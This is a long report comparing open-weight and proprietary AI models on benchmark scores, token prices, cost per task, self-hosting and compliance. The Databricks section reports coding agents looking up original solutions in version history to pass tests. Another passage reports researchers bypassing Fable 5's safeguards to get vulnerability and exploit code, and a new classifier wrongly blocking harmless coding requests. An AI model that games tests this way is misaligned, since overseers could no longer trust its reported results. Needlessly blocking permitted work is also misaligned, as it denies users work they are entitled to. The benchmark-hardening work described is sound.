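| Long software tasks | FrontierSWE | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 | Apparently Moonshot |
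| Professional knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Kimi K3: 1543 Elo | Claude Fable 5: 1574 Elo | Artificial Analysis |
| Professional knowledge work | GDPval-AA v2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5: 92 Elo higher | Artificial Analysis |
| Retrieval from 1 million tokens | Multi-needle retrieval | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% | Compiled by Mozilla |

Open-weight models do best at building websites. In the Frontend Code Arena, developers vote on finished pages without knowing which model wrote them, and Kimi K3 led in six of the seven categories. Voters judging a page may miss faults in the code behind it.

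Terminal-Bench tests how well models use typed commands to run programs, edit files and fix systems. On an older version, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8, but scores that high leave little room to tell strong models apart. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, reports that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Opus 5.5 on the harder version 4.0.

On longer software tasks, the gap depends on the test. Fable 5 scored about five points higher than K3 on FrontierSWE, which uses real software-engineering tickets. FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from the coding company Cognition, has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, K3.1 Pro 25.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%, according to 杨. So the open-weight models were about level with Google, which trailed Anthropic and OpenAI by several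 points on the overall index.

SemiAnalysis ran its own agent tests in August, covering terminal work, web research, banking tasks and software engineering. Kimi K3 may have had a higher combined score than Fable 5, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to the software Anthropic builds around the model, such as Claude Code, and partly to the limits of benchmarks. Buyers compare whole products, so a good open-weight model can lose to a proprietary one of similar ability.

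AA-Briefcase tests professional knowledge work with fully private questions. Models receive thousands of files from a simulated workplace and must produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. Fable 5 leads K3 by 31 points, which under the standard Elo formula means it would win about 54% of comparisons, while its 92-point lead on GDPval-AA means about 63%. K3's analysis was as good as Fable's, but its presentation was weaker, and it met 51% of the graders' criteria compared with Fable's 56%. The importance of that five-point gap depends partly on how much a failed task costs the buyer.

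The widest gap is in retrieval from long documents. In a multi-needle test, where a model must find several facts scattered through a very long text, DeepSeek V4-Pro found fewer than half as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts up to 1 million tokens, but that does not show how reliably it finds facts within them. Proprietary models also have trouble with long documents. On GDP.pdf, where a model must meet every criterion for a question about a professional document, GPT-6 Astra led with just 33.2%, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September.

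Open-weight models lag further behind on some specialised skills than on the general indexes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly, tested with 60 photos from three IKEA builds, and six to seven months for cyberattack skills.

### Whether the gap will close

SemiAnalysis makes the most detailed case that open-weight models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a proprietary lab takes the lead with a new kind of model, and other labs then work out how it did so. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the agent era. The firm concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

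Three eras are a small sample, and the result depends on the choice of model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. SemiAnalysis also measures the time to match the model that opened each era, which is easier than matching the current leader. In the agent era OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, so stronger models were already on sale by the time an open-weight model matched Opus 4.5. Mozilla's METR fit is consistent with the halving trend, as the horizon of open-weight models doubled every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. If both rates held, the 1.74-fold difference would disappear in about eleven months, but the faster rise of proprietary models on the Progress Index since September is a reason to doubt that they will.

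Distillation is one reason followers can move fast, because they can learn from a stronger model's outputs without having to discover the method behind them. In July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it better explains how open-weight models stay close than how they could take the lead.

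Published research also helps open-weight models catch up. SemiAnalysis notes that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing work on letting models use more computation for each answer. OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, and by Raschka's measure DeepSeek R1 reached the same level 130 days later.

A third argument is that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so a lab with much less of it can build a model that is nearly as capable. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, while xAI's proprietary Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10^26, about 86 times as many. K2.5 came out six months later and scored slightly higher on the ECI (148.2 against 147.4). The comparison gives the argument some support, but Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, and better training methods could explain the result without diminishing returns.

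The same estimates also support the opposite view. OpenAI used about seven times as much computation for GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, which came out more than eight months later. More computation still helps open-weight developers, so a lab that could afford seven times as much would probably use it. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 substantially more post-training, and it reports gains in every domain.

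Money and data may also keep proprietary labs ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that these labs can train directly on feedback from their users, and that the long-term course depends more on economics than on ability. When other companies run an open-weight model, its developer often gets neither the feedback nor the revenue. In another essay, Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On this view, open-weight models could stay a few months behind indefinitely, even if each one beats the previous leading model.

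Tuning to public tests may make the gap look smaller than it is. A developer can raise a model's score on a well-known test by training it on closely similar exercises, without improving it much elsewhere. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on eight private tests, but only 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. The jump from 3 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index fits this explanation, since 60% of version 5 uses private questions or held-out answers. But Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests with new ones, and the totals don't show how much of the jump came from secrecy and how much from different tasks. Tuning can't account for all of Kimi K3's strength, since it came second on the private AA-Briefcase test.

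Public comparisons also omit unreleased models. Epoch and Raschka both warn that proprietary labs may have reached a given score well before releasing a model that achieved it. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and Anthropic may have held its Mythos model for about 114 days before launching Fable 5. Adding a public lag of 93 days to a 114-day delay would put the open-weight release nearly seven months after the proprietary lab finished its model. Part of that time would be the open-weight developer's own delay between training and release.

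## Price per token, cost per task and the cost of self-hosting

In early December 2026, a million output tokens cost $40 from Claude Fable 5.2, $10 from Kimi K3.1 Pro and between $0.60 and $1.20 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Open-weight models have far lower list prices than the proprietary leaders, but the difference in cost per completed task may not be the same, because models may need very different numbers of tokens for the same task and fail at different rates. A company that runs a model itself pays for hardware and staff instead of tokens, regardless of how much the model is used.

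### List prices

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. Most come from Willison (2026). The Fable 5.2 prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the V4.1 Flash prices from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

| Model | Kind | Input | Output | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra | Proprietary | $8 | $40 | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | $4 | $20 | Oct 2026 |
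| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Proprietary | $4 (was $2) | $20 (was $10) | From 1 Dec 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $2 | $10 | Oct 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Proprietary | $2 | $10 | Nov 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | $0.15; $0.30 at peak hours | $0.60; $1.20 at peak hours | Oct 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5; GPT-6 Luna; Muse Ember | Proprietary | $0.10 | $0.50 | Nov 2026, shorter prompts |

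Open-weight models are not cheaper as a class. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much per token as the two most expensive models, but the same as the proprietary GPT-6.2 Sol. Among the cheapest models, three small proprietary ones cost less than DeepSeek's and are not obviously worse. Meta's Muse Ember scored up to 36 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in November, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 32 in October. Vercel's customers paid nearly eight times as much for the average closed token as for the average open-weight one in August, largely because of which models they chose.

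Agents complicate the comparison because they repeatedly reread their own growing history, and sellers charge much less for input they have already processed and stored. This "cached" input costs $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2, $0.01 on Luna and $0.003 on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash off-peak. A job in which an agent rereads a million cached tokens over many short steps, takes in 50,000 new ones and writes 20,000 costs $1.40 on Fable 5.2, 2.5 cents on Luna and 2.25 cents on V4.1 Flash. V4.1 Flash is therefore slightly cheaper than Luna for this job, even though its headline prices are higher.

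The same text can come to a different number of tokens on different models, because each developer decides how its models split up text. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it kept the previous version's standard price per token but changed how text was split. Willison (2026) found that an English document came to 42% more tokens than before, and a Chinese one to only 1% more. For customers working in English, this amounted to a large price rise.

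### How competing hosts affect an open model's price

Any company with enough chips can sell access to the same open-weight model, while competitors of a proprietary model have to offer a different one. If serving an open-weight model costs $1 per million tokens and its developer charges $5, another host can charge $3 and still profit, and a third can then undercut it at $2. In theory, prices fall until they just cover the cost of serving, including a normal return on the hardware.

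Prices for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly small model under a permissive licence, fit this account. After its August price rise, DeepSeek charged $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output off-peak. According to its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, the host Doubleword charges $0.09 and $0.18 for the same version, although it mainly sells batch processing and has limited capacity for immediate answers.

There is much less sign of price competition for the largest models. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists prices for immediate use that match DeepSeek's own peak rates. When Kimi K3's weights came out in July, seven providers offered it through OpenRouter, and Willison noted that most charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. Moonshot's licence, which requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, may have discouraged price cuts, but V4 Pro's licence has no such clause. Few hosts can run models of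 this size, and when chips are scarce, a host has little reason to charge less than customers will pay.

### DeepSeek's price rise of August 2026

DeepSeek originally charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro. In May it made a 75% discount permanent, which left the price at $0.87 (Engadget, *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*). On 16 August it raised the price to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The price of V4 Flash rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times. Mozilla describes this as the first rise in an open model's list price.

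Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) reported a maximum increase much larger than the rise in output prices. The figure matches the rise in V4 Pro's cached input price, from $0.003625 per million tokens to $0.044 at peak hours. Excluding new input, an agent that reread a million cached tokens and wrote 20,000 would have cost 2.1 cents before the rise and 12.3 cents at peak hours after it, nearly six times as much.

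Many foreign customers faced a smaller increase. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, or 35 hours a week. These are office hours in China but evening and night in the United States. An American company that used V4 Pro only during its working day therefore paid 2.3 times as much for output as before, while a Shanghai company that did the same mostly paid 4.6 times as much. The American company's new price was still 43% below the original price.

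DeepSeek said it was adjusting prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". The most likely reason is a shortage of computing power, since peak pricing moves work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle, and Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reported that demand for computing was outpacing supply. Rai also points to investors' expectations, which DeepSeek's founder had to start considering because the company was raising money and preparing to list its shares.

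DeepSeek reversed part of the rise in less than a month. On 10 September it replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash, which cost 9% less for output, 32% less for new input and 57% less for cached input. The company attributed the cut to a cheaper design. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the new model activates 8 billion parameters to process input and 16 billion to generate output, and it needs about a quarter as much memory per token to store an agent's history. Its output still costs more than twice as much as V4 Flash's did in July.

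### Whether sellers subsidise low prices

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the cheapest sellers lose money on each token. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), he estimates that serving a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens. At the midpoint of $7, Anthropic would keep 72% of Opus 4.8's $25 output price as gross margin, while Meta would lose 65% of Muse Spark 1.1's $4.25 price. Rolfes argues that prices have fallen faster than serving costs and that Meta's advertising income and other companies' borrowing cover the difference.

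The estimate has two weaknesses. First, it applies one serving cost to models of very different sizes. By November OpenAI was selling Luna's output at $0.50, which would be 7% of that cost. It is more likely that a small model costs far less to run. Second, the margin calculation leaves out what customers pay for input. In Rolfes's example task, with 60,000 tokens in and 12,000 out, input accounts for about 60% of Muse Spark's revenue.

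That analysis covers only proprietary sellers, but the same question arises for DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the hardware cost of running V4 Pro for long agent tasks at about 0.75 to 1.8 cents per million tokens, depending on the chip. DeepSeek's lowest rate for the model, which applies to cached input off-peak, has been 2.2 cents since August, so even its cheapest tokens would cover the hardware cost SemiAnalysis estimates. Before August the lowest rate was only 0.36 cents, but output, at 87 cents, would have made up the difference if it was at least 0.4% to 1.7% of all tokens, depending on the chip.

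That calculation is for busy machines that answer at moderate speed. A chip can serve many customers at once because it reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole group, but each customer then waits longer. When every customer gets 200 tokens a second, V4 Pro costs $1.41 to $5.92 per million tokens to run, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. The test uses eight input tokens for each output token. DeepSeek charges an average of $0.81 per million tokens off-peak for that mix, so it would lose money selling that speed at that price. Sellers charge more for faster answers. Anthropic, for example, doubles Fable 5.2's price for answers up to 2.5 times as fast.

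DeepSeek's prices probably covered the cost of serving its models at ordinary speeds. Doubleword's lower price for V4 Flash supports this, since a host with no model of its own to promote has less reason to sell at a loss. However, the SemiAnalysis costs are for a very large cloud company that owns its chips, and DeepSeek's costs may be higher. The SemiAnalysis costs also exclude research and training, which a developer has to pay for from revenue, investment or state support.

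### From tokens to finished tasks

Besides paying for tokens, a buyer has to allow for failures. If the tokens for one attempt cost c, the attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs the buyer F, the expected cost is

C = c + (1 − p)F

F includes whatever a failure leads to, such as an employee's time to find and repair the mistake, or a refund to a customer. Suppose a closed model costs $2.00 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while an open one costs $0.30 and succeeds 90% of the time. Their expected costs are equal when

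2.00 + 0.05F = 0.30 + 0.10F

which gives F = $34. If a failure costs $10, the open model costs $1.30 per task and the closed one $2.50. If a failure costs $100, the open model costs $10.30 and the closed one $7.00. Rolfes values ten minutes of a worker's time at $17, so at that rate the closed model becomes the cheaper choice once a failure takes more than twenty minutes to put right.

The threshold is the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate, so a small change in either success rate can move it a lot. If the open model succeeded 94% of the time, a failure would have to cost more than $170 for the closed model to be worth its higher price. If it succeeded 85% of the time, the figure would be $17. Few buyers know their success rates that precisely. With 100 separate test tasks for each model, a five-point difference has a margin of error of about seven points either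 way, so a buyer could not be confident which model was better.

Rolfes uses a slightly different formula, in which the buyer keeps trying until the task succeeds:

C = [c + (1 − p)F] / p

This lowers the threshold in the example from $34 to $30.30. Rolfes applied the formula to two proprietary models, with F set at $17. Opus 4.8 came to $2.56 per completed task and Muse Spark 1.1 to $5.83, even though Opus cost nearly five times as much per attempt. But this result comes from Rolfes's assumption that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%. The formula also treats each attempt as independent. Rolfes points out that in practice a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, which makes the less reliable model even more expensive.

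Buyers can also use both models, trying the open one first and sending only its failures to the closed one, if an automatic test catches every failure at almost no cost. In the example above, that costs $0.30 plus a tenth of $2.00, or $0.50 per task on average. Even if the closed model solved only half of the tasks the open one failed, together they would succeed 95% of the time, matching the closed model alone at a quarter of the cost. The saving disappears if somebody has to check every answer by hand.

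### Measured costs per task

Artificial Analysis records what it pays to run its own tests on each model. In June 2026, it reported costs per task of $3.25 for Fable 5, $1.78 for Opus 4.8, $0.99 for GPT-5.5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored within a point of Opus 4.8 at little more than half the cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 12 points below Opus 4.8. These costs predate the August price rise.

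By autumn the difference had narrowed for the strongest open-weight models. In a chart from Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduced, the full set of tests cost $3,658 on Kimi K3, $2,503 on GLM-5.3, $5,324 on GPT-6 Astra and $13,129 on Claude Fable 5.1. K3's list price was 30% of Astra's, but its test bill was 69% as large, so K3 used over twice as many tokens or a more expensive mix of them. Google's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon cost $2,407, less than either open model. Argon's price doubled on 1 December, so the same run would now cost about $4,800. These figures include only the cost of tokens, not what a wrong answer costs the buyer.

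### Databricks' coding benchmark

In July, Databricks published *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, a comparison by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues. They built the tasks from recent code changes that Databricks engineers had written and merged. They chose self-contained changes that had good tests and represented typical work in languages including Python, Go, Scala and Rust. For each one, they wrote a description of the goal that left out the solution, then set the tests aside.

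An agent worked on each task until it declared that it had finished. The team then added the hidden tests and counted the attempt as a success if the code passed. They did not use a language model as the judge because they had found that this rewards answers for sounding right. They also checked every task by hand and rewrote some tests that were too strict, such as one that accepted only an exact string and so failed correct solutions with different wording.

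Some early scores looked too good. The team read the agents' logs and found that the original solution was still in the code's version history, where an agent could look it up. They blocked access to the history during each run.

GLM 5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, reached the top group and tied statistically with Claude Opus 4.8 on quality. It cost $1.28 per task, $0.66 less than Opus at $1.94. A statistical tie does not rule out a small real difference in quality. If Opus succeeded two percentage points more often, it would be the cheaper choice, by the earlier formula, once a failure cost more than $33.

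Claude Sonnet 5 cost more per task than Opus, even though Opus's tokens were about 1.7 times as expensive, because Sonnet used 1.9 times as many. Sonnet cost $2.09 per task and solved 81% of the tasks, while Opus solved 87%.

The choice of harness, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what text it receives at each step, affected cost even more than the choice of model. Gaba and colleagues ran the same models with Pi, a simple harness, and with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. In some cases, cost per task differed by more than a factor of two with no change in quality, mainly because Pi sent about a third as much text per step. By comparison, Opus cost only 1.5 times as much as GLM. A company may therefore save more by changing its harness than by switching from a closed model to an open one.

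The Databricks comparison is better evidence for buyers of coding agents than most public tests, because its tasks are private and the graders ran the code. But it covers only one company's code, and passing tests doesn't show that code is easy to maintain. Databricks also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to GLM. The July prices and models are now out of date. The version updated on 10 November covers nine developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot.

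### What self-hosting costs

A company that hosts a model itself pays for its machines by the hour, and the cost per token depends on how much work they do. With an hourly hardware cost of H dollars, a full-load speed of T tokens a second, and a utilisation of U (the fraction of that capacity that people actually use), the cost per million tokens is

H / (0.0036 × T × U)

since a machine that processes one token a second gets through 0.0036 million an hour. Hardware that costs $24 an hour and can process 5,000 tokens a second has a cost of $2.67 per million tokens at 50% utilisation and $13.33 at 10%.

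SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives measured costs for running Kimi K2.6, a model with 1 trillion parameters. An Nvidia H200 chip costs a large cloud company that owns it $1.22 an hour. At 24 tokens a second per user, running the model on H200s costs $0.32 per million tokens, input and output together, which implies that each chip processes about 1,060 tokens a second across all users. The cost rises to $0.39 at 39 tokens a second per user. AMD's MI325X is cheaper by the hour, at $1.10, but costs $0.67 per million tokens at the slower speed because it processes fewer tokens per second.

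Staff costs vary too much between companies for a single figure, so the table below assumes two engineers who each cost their employer $200,000 a year, or about $33,000 a month together. They look after either one server with eight H200 chips or ten such servers. The table gives the cost per million tokens.

| Utilisation | Illustrative hardware ($24 an hour) | Kimi K2.6, hardware only | One server and two engineers | Ten servers and two engineers |
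|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.33 | $0.32 | $1.82 | $0.47 |
| 50% | $2.67 | $0.64 | $3.63 | $0.94 |
| 10% | $13.33 | $3.20 | $18.17 | $4.70 |

With one server, the engineers cost almost five times as much as the hardware. A small company would need to run the server at nearly full capacity, about 22 billion tokens a month, to get below $2. A company that rents its chips also pays the owner's profit margin, so its hardware would cost more.

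A single company will find it hard to reach high utilisation with only its own work. If employees use a model only during a 45-hour working week, the machines are idle at least 73% of the time. A host can serve customers in different time zones and sell spare capacity at a discount to those who can wait. Moonshot, for example, charges 60% of its standard price for batch jobs, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*.

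The SemiAnalysis test uses eight input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, without caching, list prices average $0.20 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak and $0.40 at peak hours, $2.89 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and $11.56 for Claude Fable 5.2. One half-used server would therefore cost more per token than Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro, a newer and stronger model. Ten half-used servers would cost about a third as much per token as K3.1 Pro, but more than twice V4.1 Flash's peak price.

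Self-hosting can save a company a lot of money if it would otherwise buy the most expensive proprietary model and a weaker one would meet its needs. A company with one server and two engineers would break even against Fable 5.2's price at about 3.5 billion tokens a month. Self-hosting rarely saves money compared with a cheap hosted open-weight model, unless the company has a large, steady workload or already has suitable machines and staff to run them.

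Choosing and testing a model costs money before a company puts it into use. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, interviewed technology executives who were still working out which model to use, how to host it and whether it needed fine-tuning. Companies repeat some of this work whenever they move to a newer model. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named complex deployment. Iz Beltagy of the research institute Ai2 told Kulp that companies become interested in open models once they have finished prototyping and have enough traffic for the cost of each request to matter.

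## Control, compliance and the work of running a model

Self-hosting usually costs more per token than using a cheap host, so companies that do it tend to have reasons other than saving money. Amazon's Ergo is a recent example. In *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, Gupta writes that the model trails the closed leaders and costs more to self-host, and that businesses accept both drawbacks to keep their data in house. Ergo came out on 1 December, so this describes plans more than experience. Many other companies pay several times as much per token for closed models that score no better on public tests. Companies make both choices partly because of what they get besides the model's answers.

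### What a company gains by holding the weights

Falconer (2026) writes in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that companies in healthcare, law and finance often cannot send data to an outside API. Self-hosting avoids this problem. For many other companies, a contract with a closed provider would work nearly as well as self-hosting. The provider can promise not to train on the customer's data and to delete each request after answering it.

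But those terms can change from one model to the next. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this had "real costs for us with customers". A company that had to delete data immediately under its own rules could not have used Anthropic's newest model.

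A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model keeps the tuned model. In an open letter of August 2026, Microsoft (2026) argued that this lets customers keep the specialised abilities and knowledge they build up when they change supplier. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it rents out machines that run such models. A closed provider's fine-tuning service may give equally good answers with less work, but the customer can't take the adjusted weights elsewhere and loses its version if the provider withdraws the underlying model. A closed service is therefore enough for a company that only wants better answers now. When new models displace old ones within weeks, even a tuned model that the company keeps may soon be worse than a newer untuned one, and the company has to tune again.

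Some companies want a model version that stays the same. *Model inference, model products, and AI applications* describes a team that relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and feared its retirement, because newer reasoning models were a poor fit for simple jobs such as filtering out irrelevant questions. A provider cannot retire weights saved on a company's own disks. A contract could keep an old version of a proprietary model available for a few years, which would satisfy most buyers. It is probably harder to get the provider to promise not to change the filters around the model, which can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

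The developer of an open model can also change the version it offers through its own API. But when DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash on its service, the old weights were already public, so customers who preferred them could use another host or run the model themselves.

Software companies also worry that their supplier will enter their market. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that avoiding this risk was one attraction of open-weight models, along with lower cost and faster responses. In 2025 Anthropic cut off access for Windsurf, which makes coding tools, and later restored it. tremendous.blog (2025) attributes the cut-off to worry about competition. A contract can require notice before access ends and limit what the provider does with the customer's data, but few providers are likely to promise never to sell a similar product. Open weights wouldn't prevent a provider from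 selling one either, but they do remove a competitor's power over the customer's price and access, if the licence allows the customer's kind of business.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. The export-control order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

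Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could do the same, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic gave no date for restoring access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

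Few companies can have lost anything critical, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. But in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, developers and executives told Palazzolo that they had been hurt by building apps on closed models that were then withdrawn. The same order would harm users much more if the model had been on sale for a year.

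A contract with Anthropic would not have kept the model running, because the company had to obey the order. A contract with a second provider would have been more useful, and many companies already have one. Falconer cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that 37% of enterprises ran five or more models in production. However, American providers are all subject to the same government. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

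An open-weight model on the customer's own servers is a better backup, because a government order to the developer doesn't switch off existing copies. A hosted copy gives less protection, since a government can also order the host to shut it off.

Better identity checks might have let some customers keep their access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need checks on users' nationality. The government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of American organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.

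Fable 5 came back under the same name but behaved differently for customers because it had a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Those requests then went to the older Opus 4.8.

The move to open-weight models began before the suspension, though the suspension may have sped it up. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open-weight models already accounted for most of the tokens on OpenRouter ten days before the order.

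### What closed providers sell besides the model

A closed provider usually supplies the paperwork that a customer's auditors ask for. Mozilla counts SOC 2 certification, an outside auditor's report on how a company protects data, among closed providers' advantages. A company that hosts its own model has to include the model and its servers in its own audits. A closed provider's certificates cover only its own systems, however, so the customer still has to account for what it builds on them.

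Closed providers may also offer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the customer's legal costs if, for example, the model's output infringes a copyright. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), written by the law firm Cooley for companies considering open-weight models, warns that self-hosted models may come without this protection, whether the claim is over copyright or over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. Cooley recommends human review, documentation and deciding in advance who bears the liability. An indemnity's value depends on its limits and exceptions, and a large company may be able to bear the risk itself more easily than a small one.

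Support matters to companies without their own specialists. Shekar Ayyar, chief executive of the networking company Arrcus, said in Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* that open source often fails for business reasons rather than technical ones. Ayyar thinks it needs a known company behind it, as Linux has Red Hat. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports Mozilla figures showing that AI projects with an established vendor's support reach production 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those built entirely in-house. These figures cover AI projects in general. Companies may also hire vendors for the projects they care about most, in which case support explains only part of the difference.

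Many customers want a finished product. Interconnects compares the leading closed labs to Apple, because they sell integrated technology that is hard to copy, and to Microsoft, because they sell subscriptions across the economy. Coding agents such as Claude Code are integrated products, in which the same company builds the model and its harness. In one case Shrivastava describes, an outside developer's harness beat a lab's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months, the lab had adapted its harness to its latest model and overtaken the best outside one.

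Finally, a closed provider runs the machines for its customers, though large companies with good engineers can do this well themselves. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, writes that the payments company Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% after moving to open models running on vLLM, a free program for serving them. Stripe now handles 50 million requests a day with a third of the chips it needed before. But if Stripe already had the chips, much of the saving probably came from better software rather than from leaving a closed provider.

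Most of these advantages come from buying a service, and a company can buy an open-weight model as a service too. A third-party host can handle the machines, security audits and support. The customer's data then goes to the host, but the customer can move the same model to another host if the price or terms get worse. Of these advantages, finished products are probably the hardest for hosts to match.

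### The Mozilla and SlashData survey

In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI functions to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. Open models were more widely used, but fewer of their users had put them into a working product or service.

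| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Users with a pilot | 60% | 65% |
| Users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
| The same, at businesses with 2 to 50 employees | 53% | 54% |
| The same, at enterprises with more than 1,000 employees | 57% | 73% |

Each production rate covers only the developers who use that kind of model. Of all the developers surveyed, about 40% ran an open model in production (51% of the 79% who used one) and about 45% ran a closed one (63% of 71%), so the 12-point difference in production rates is only about four points in the whole sample. News coverage has sometimes missed this distinction. Shrivastava, for example, gives 73% and 57% as the shares of large enterprises that have adopted closed and open AI, but they are production rates among developers who already use each kind.

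SlashData's main conclusion, based on comparing companies by size, is that a lack of supporting tools and services holds back open models. Large enterprises have more money and expertise than small businesses, and their developers put closed models into production much more often. If a lack of money or expertise also held back open models, large enterprises should show a similar rise for those, but they do not.

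The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The company-size figures come from 954 professional developers, split into several groups. If each group had about 300 people, the four-point rise for open models would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the true rise could be zero or more than ten points. Other explanations are also possible, such as stricter legal and security approval at large companies.

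Developers who were asked what they found difficult about open models named security, privacy or compliance (26%) almost as often as infrastructure costs. They named a lack of specialised support (22%) almost as often as maintenance and deployment. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough, and 12% reported no major difficulty. The answers varied by region, with security and compliance named by 39% of developers in South Asia but 18% in Greater China.

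According to Shrivastava, 28% of developers who chose open models gave privacy as their main reason, just behind lower cost at 30%. SlashData's analyst Álvaro Ruiz Cubero, quoted on Mozilla's blog, said 31% of buyers put licensing terms first and 26% ownership. These percentages are too close to show which reason matters most, and they may come from different questions. An open-weight model gives a company control over its data, but the company then has to secure the system and prove to regulators that it has done so.

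To find out why developers had abandoned open models, Mozilla compared the difficulties named by former and current users. Former users mentioned cost and compliance about as often as current users did. Carey reports that former users most often named integration, maintenance and operational complexity.

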